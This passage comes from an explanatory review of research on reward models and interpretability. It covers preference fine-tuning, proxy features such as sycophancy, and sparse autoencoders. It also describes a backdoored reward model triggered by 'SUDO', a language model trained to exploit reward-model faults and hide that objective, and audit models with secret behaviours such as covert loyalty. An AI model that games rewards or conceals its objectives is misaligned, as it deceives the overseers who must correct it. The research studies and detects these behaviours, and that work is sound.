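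$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(b)}+\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $p=0.5$, the last term is zero and the model keeps its original preference. If the starting model gives $a$ a probability of 99% and $b$ 1%, and $\beta=0.1$, people have to choose $b$ in about 61% of comparisons to bring the model to even odds. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, doesn't tie the model to its starting preference in this way. If half the examples give $a$ and half give $b$, the model learns to give them equal probabilities.

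Liu, Xu and colleagues found this pattern in practice in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026). They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, which gave the copies political preferences of different strengths. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every copy to an even balance with a mix of new answers between 40:60 and 60:40. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and those with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mix. Preferences from pretraining may be harder or easier to remove than these, which came from fine-tuning.

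Developers could also change the pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. In two of them, about 1% of the data consisted of artificial documents about AI systems behaving badly or well. The researchers then used two sets of questions to ask how an AI assistant would act in scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful option, such as avoiding shutdown. The documents covered the scenarios in the first set but not the second. The table gives the share of harmful choices before any further training.

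| Pretraining data | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. On the first set of questions, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples still chose the harmful option less often than the ordinary one (9% of the time, compared with 34%). The effect of the bad examples did not last, and the model pretrained on them now made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one.

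These results are about language models, but Tice and colleagues' four base models would allow a better test of inheritance in reward models, because they differ only in their pretraining data. Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture, vocabulary and instruction training, so comparing them cannot show which difference a reward model inherits. If reward models built on the four models with identical preferences scored descriptions of AI behaviour differently, the cause would have to be the pretraining text.

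## Finding proxy features inside reward models and language models

The features that raise a reward model's score may include proxies, such as an answer's length or how much it flatters the user. Researchers can look for these proxies by editing answers and comparing the scores, or by breaking down the activations that produce the scores.

### Answers that differ in one property

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, edited answers to exaggerate one of five properties: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. They used the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues, so that both answers in a pair have the side effects of rewriting. They collected 100 pairs for each property and asked three people to judge each pair. They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data.

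Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model prefers the exaggerated answer in pair $i$ and 0 if not, and let $p_i$ be 1 if the majority of people prefer it and 0 otherwise. The researchers measured

$$\text{skew}=\frac1N\sum_i m_i,\qquad \text{disagreement}=\frac1N\sum_i|m_i-p_i|$$

Across the five properties, the reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed on over 50%, which is worse than chance.

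A reward model's strong preference for a feature is not enough to show that the model is at fault, because people may share that preference. The reward models in the study chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people also liked lists, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, roughly half the time, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. Two judges who each choose the flattering answer at random half the time would disagree on 50% of pairs, so the reward models were only slightly better than chance at predicting which flattering answers people would like.

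Language models used as judges, such as GPT-4o, chose the flattering answer more often, in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

The disagreement figures may be somewhat too high. People could declare a tie, but the formula counts their judgment as 0 unless a majority chose the exaggerated answer. So if people consider two answers equal and a reward model slightly prefers the longer one, that counts as disagreement.

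Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the five properties had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that reward models can turn a slight imbalance in the data into a strong preference. The edited answers also contain more jargon than most training answers, so a reward model may be extending a mild and mostly harmless preference to cases its data did not cover. The training data cannot fully explain these preferences, since Fein and colleagues found that length bias varied between reward models from the same training pipeline.

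The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with more data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given property, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. Further training on these pairs lowered average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% and left the average RewardBench score essentially unchanged. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Because the property occurs only in the rejected answer of each new pair, training on them teaches the reward model to penalise lists even where people like them.

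### How a sparse autoencoder works

Edited pairs can test only the properties someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder can suggest others, because it learns features from a network's activations without anyone naming them in advance.

A language model can represent many more properties than it has activations in a layer, so a single activation usually takes part in representing several of them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector $x$ of $d$ activations as a much longer list $z$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. In a common version,

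$$z=\operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ small over many texts. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

Suppose there are two activations and three feature directions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The vector $(3,4)$ is three times the first direction plus four times the second, or five times the third. With $K=1$, the autoencoder can use only one direction, so it has to use the third. If the network computes $(3,4)$ whenever a text is rude, the autoencoder has a single feature for rudeness, even though neither activation represents rudeness by itself.

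To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. Neither the training nor the labelling involves the reward. Whether a feature affects the score is a separate question from whether its label is right.

### A reward model built from labelled features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the first of these questions easy to answer by building SARM, a reward model with an autoencoder inside it. They trained the autoencoder on middle-layer activations from a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the activations at the last token of each sentence, which they expected to reflect the meaning of the whole sentence. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most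 192 are active at once.

They then discarded the layers above the middle one, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the lower layers and a new set of weights on the Skywork preferences. The score is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\,z_i$$

Each active feature contributes exactly $w_iz_i$, so nobody has to estimate its contribution afterwards.

Features that GPT-4o labelled "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations" have positive weights, while those it labelled "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice" have negative ones. These signs seem sensible, but the sample passages fit the labels loosely. Two of the three passages for "calculations and programming" end with a boxed final answer, so the feature may partly detect finished solutions. One passage for "ethical considerations" only invites the user to ask more questions, and one for "derogatory and offensive"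 is a mild joke about tourists in a bar.

To test whether they could control the reward model, Zhang and colleagues chose the feature most associated with preferred answers to safety questions and multiplied its weight by a constant. On another benchmark, scores for good answers to safety questions rose clearly, while scores for all other answers, including bad answers to the same questions, hardly changed. Since a larger weight must change the score wherever the feature is active, the experiment tests where the feature is active. The results show that it separates good from bad answers to safety questions beyond the data used to select it. They do not show whether the feature responds to safety itself or to something typical of safe answers, such as the wording of a refusal.

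The design did not reduce the reward model's accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Llama-based Skywork model. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4. The pretrained features are therefore useful for predicting preferences, but they could be just as useful if their labels were wrong.

### Finding the training pairs that teach safety

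Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied an autoencoder to reward models that already existed, and tested its features by changing the training data. They first trained two small Llama-based reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. For each of the autoencoder's 16,384 features, they added up its activations over all chosen answers ($h_i^+$) and all rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and computed

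$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

where the constant $C$ stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-ranked features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that received the top rating. In a check on 500 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

The researchers used these features to give every preference pair a safety score, which is high if the chosen answer activates the "safe" features much more than the rejected one does. They reversed the preference in the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. For comparison, they also reversed random pairs and the pairs whose answers the original reward model scored furthest apart. The smaller reward model originally scored 92.3 for safety and 89.4 for general chat on RewardBench. The table gives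 the scores of the versions trained on altered data.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Safety, 0.5% reversed | Safety, 5% reversed | Chat, 5% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest difference in reward | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Autoencoder's safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing about 500 well-chosen pairs lowered the safety score by nine points, and reversing ten times as many lowered it by 20 without harming chat. Removing the pairs with the lowest safety scores, to raise safety instead, had a much smaller effect. At best, it raised the same reward model's score by 1.9 points, to 94.2. Reversing random pairs had raised the score by 0.9 points, which suggests how much the scores vary by chance.

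This experiment shows that the features identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, but not that the original reward model's scores depend on those features, because Shi and colleagues changed the data, not the activations. A simple text classifier that recognises refusals might also have picked out many of the same pairs, and neither comparison method rules this out.

The highest-ranked feature's score of 0.59 means that it was more active in the chosen answers, which were supposed to be the safer ones. Yet GPT-4o described it as responding to content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, so someone who read only that label would expect the feature to count against an answer. One possible explanation for the mismatch is that a careful refusal names the harm it warns against.

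### Averaging out suspicious features

Process reward models score each step of a solution. They can guide a search in which a language model proposes several next steps and the program keeps those with the highest scores. In an example from *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025), a process reward model gave a score of 0.973 to an impossible step, which required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5.

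The researchers attribute such errors to properties of a step, such as its style or length, that correlated with high scores in training but have nothing to do with correctness. To find these properties, they trained autoencoders on the reward model's activations and compared incorrect steps that had high scores against all other steps. They used a $t$-test to select features whose average activation differed between the two groups.

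They then removed each selected feature's influence by averaging over the values it might have taken:

$$\hat R(x)=\sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\,Z=z]\;P(Z=z)$$

Here $x$ is the solution so far, $Y$ the score and $Z$ the feature's activation. To compute the sum, they set the activation to each typical value in turn, rebuilt the hidden state and rescored it with the reward model. Suppose a feature is absent from 80% of steps, and a step would score 0.95 with the feature and 0.55 without it. The step's adjusted score is $0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.55=0.63$, whether or not it has the feature.

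Using the adjusted scores in the search raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH (competition problems) and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K (school problems). The adjustment lowered the scores of the wrong but highly rated steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected other steps. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

Song and colleagues changed activations inside the reward model, so they have more direct evidence than *SAFER* that the selected features affect the score. Their claim that the features are unrelated to correctness is weaker. A $t$-test can detect very small differences in a large sample. With 1,000 steps in one group and 100,000 in the other, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations passes their threshold of 4. A feature for a difficult kind of algebra could pass because wrong steps are common there, even though the reward model must recognise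 that algebra to score it properly. Random features are also a weak baseline, since most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given step. A fairer comparison would use random features that are active as often as the selected ones.

### Preferences that flip when the wording changes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for fragile features by making small changes that reverse a reward model's choice. In the first kind of change, GPT-4o repeatedly rewords the parts of each answer that the score is most sensitive to, until the preference flips. In the second, the researchers add a warning to the better answer and a sentence of praise to the worse one. The third applies to a reward model whose training data was deliberately corrupted with a backdoor, so that the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences.

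The researchers trained small classifiers to recognise altered pairs using either the reward model's activations or autoencoder features computed from them. On reworded pairs from a dataset about harmless behaviour, the classifier for a Llama-based Skywork reward model was right 50.9% of the time with the raw activations and 94.6% with the autoencoder features. They conclude that the autoencoder separates stable from unstable features, which are mixed together in the raw activations.

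Another difference, in how the activations were averaged, may explain part of the gap. The researchers applied the autoencoder to every token and then averaged the resulting features over the answer, but they averaged the raw activations directly. An unusual word that strongly activates one feature remains visible in the feature average but can disappear in the raw average. The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of instability, because GPT-4o had reworded all the altered answers. Testing it on rewordings that did not flip the preference would help distinguish style from instability.

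The paper then tests ways to restore the original preferences without retraining the reward model. One method suppresses the features that the changes activated most. Another leaves the reward model unchanged and adds to its score a correction that is computed from all the autoencoder features and trained on examples of altered pairs. The table gives the percentage of flipped preferences that each method restored on the dataset about harmless behaviour, and the result of suppressing a direction in the raw activations.

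| Reward model and change | Raw direction suppressed | Features suppressed | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama), rewording | 8.0 | 29.5 | 20.5 |
| Skywork (Llama), added sentences | 10.3 | 25.2 | 81.3 |
| Skywork (Qwen), rewording | 28.6 | 44.0 | 33.3 |
| Skywork (Qwen), added sentences | 40.8 | 60.5 | 95.2 |
| Corrupted model, trigger word | 0.8 | 95.1 | 21.3 |

Suppressing features worked very well against the trigger word, which strongly activates a few features. Rewording spreads its effect over many features, and no method restored even half of the preferences that rewording had flipped in the two Skywork models. Suppression also damaged other abilities, lowering the Qwen-based model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to below 60%. The learned correction left that accuracy almost unchanged.

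The results for added sentences depend on the paper's assumption that people would still prefer the better answer after a sentence such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" is added to it. However, a reader who does not know the facts might reasonably take the warning seriously, so a reward model that scores the answer lower because of the warning has not necessarily learned a fragile feature.

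### When a feature goes with reward for another reason

All these methods except the construction of SARM select features by comparing two groups of texts, so any other difference between the groups can affect the selection. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) investigated how misleading this can be. To find features of good reasoning, they took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions written by language models during GRPO training, and trained an autoencoder on the activations that these texts produce in a Llama model.

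The method seemed to work at first. The researchers measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features, but 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the groups and projected them onto a plane.

Selecting features this way guarantees some separation. If each of 16,384 features unrelated to reward had a one in 1,000 chance of appearing to separate the groups, about 16 would pass. The researchers therefore tried a general-purpose autoencoder for the same Llama model, which had not been trained on the selected solutions. None of its features met the selection criterion. They conclude that the score of 0.79 reflects how closely their own autoencoder had fitted this set of texts.

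They next asked what distinguished the high-reward solutions from the low-reward ones. A classifier that saw only words and short phrases could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.83, or 0.75 on solutions held back from training. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-reward solution ranks above a randomly chosen low-reward one, so 0.5 is chance.) Using only a solution's length, whether it closed its reasoning section and whether it had a boxed final answer gave an AUC of 0.70. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones.

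A feature that detected only the box would therefore look like a feature of good reasoning. In these 2,000 texts, 59% of the solutions with a box have a high reward, compared with 3% of those without one. The feature would be more active in the high-reward group and would predict reward better than chance, even though it couldn't distinguish a valid argument from an invalid one that reaches the end.

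Nagilla and colleagues call this the solution-completeness confound. Their study is small, with single training runs and no edits to activations, and the AUC of 0.70 varied widely between subsets of the data. They also examined a language model's activations, not a reward model's, so their study does not refute the results on reward models. It does show which comparisons researchers need to support a claim about a feature. For instance, researchers could compare only finished solutions, or add a boxed answer to an unfinished one and see whether the feature becomes active. They could test the "calculations and programming" feature in SARM the same way.

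A reward model could also really track completeness. If adding a boxed answer to a poor solution raises the score, the reward model depends on the box as a proxy. Calling the responsible feature "reasoning" would be a mistake, because a developer who trusted that label might increase the feature's weight and so reward the proxy more.

### Forecasts of success inside a language model

Even a language model trained without a critic may forecast whether it will succeed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) claim in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* to have found such forecasts in a small share of a model's neurons (single entries in a layer's list of activations).

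The researchers trained a small network as a probe to predict from one layer's activations whether the model would answer a mathematical question correctly. They then removed inputs from the probe, starting with those with the smallest weights. The probe still predicted about equally well with less than 1% of the neurons, which they call value neurons. Predictions made before the model began its answer were only moderately accurate, while those made at the end mostly had an AUC above 0.8.

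A second kind of probe predicted how much each paragraph of a solution changed the chance of success,

$$\delta_t=\gamma V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the share of correct answers among several continuations from that point. If a paragraph raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.8 and $\gamma=1$, then $\delta_t=0.5$. A small set of neurons was again sufficient. The researchers call them dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal whether a reward is better or worse than expected. When the model wrote four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one that this probe rated highest, average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

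The probes show that the forecasts can be decoded. To test whether the model uses the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in one layer of a Qwen model to zero and measured its accuracy on 500 math problems. The unmodified model's accuracy was 75.2%.

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
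| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Neurons from a probe for the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

The value neurons are clearly important to the model, but not necessarily because they carry a forecast. Language models often have a few neurons with very large activations, and setting those to zero can disrupt everything later layers compute. A probe might select such neurons because gradient training favours inputs with large values, as in the example of the wall and the coin. The researchers call this overlap an unresolved problem and their causal evidence preliminary. The next-token probe had the same design but selected almost entirely different neurons, which is some evidence against this explanation.

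In a further test, the researchers set the value neurons in layer 2 to zero and gave the model other tasks. Its accuracy fell by 40 percentage points on school mathematics and by 16 on science questions, but changed by less than four on two sets of factual questions. They take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward. However, general damage to the model could produce the same pattern, because a factual answer may need only a few tokens while a mathematical solution needs hundreds. If the damage gave every token a 0.5% chance of containing a mistake that ruins the answer, a five-token answer would avoid such mistakes 97.5% of the time and a 500-token answer only 8% of the time.

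It is also unclear what the probe predicts before the model starts to answer. Question length alone had an average AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.67 for the value neurons, and it outperformed them in one of the four models. The neurons might represent the question's difficulty, which correlates with success just as the wall correlates with the coin.

A better test would shift the value neurons' activations between levels typical of likely success and likely failure, instead of setting them to zero. If the neurons encode a forecast that the model uses, the shift should affect how confident the model sounds or how readily it abandons an approach, but not whether it can do arithmetic. Even this result would not show what the model prefers, because a model can predict failure without trying to avoid it.

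### Audits in which the investigators do not know the answer

In all of these studies, the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set up a blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) to test whether investigators could find a hidden objective without such knowledge.

Researchers first trained a language model on artificial documents describing supposed faults of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these faults, but not all. The model also exploited faults it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

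Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had acquired it, and three found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective. In a later, unblinded comparison of techniques, the researchers found that the model could reveal its objective when they had it write the user's side of a conversation. It had been trained to keep the objective secret in its replies as an assistant.

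The result cannot show which technique made the difference, because there were only four teams and the same teams had access to both the weights and the training data. The task was also easier than some real audits would be, because the training documents described the faults in plain language. A search could find those documents, and an autoencoder could pick out the model's well-developed concepts of reward models and their faults. If a model comes to rely on a proxy through ordinary reward training, there may be no document that mentions it.

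A follow-up, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), supports this concern. It provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and uses an AI agent to investigate them. Models that had learned their behaviour from artificial documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples. Tools that examine a model's activations sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its answers. Some tools that gave useful evidence on their own did not improve the agent's results, so a method that can expose a hidden objective may still fail if the investigator cannot recognise the evidence or follow it up.
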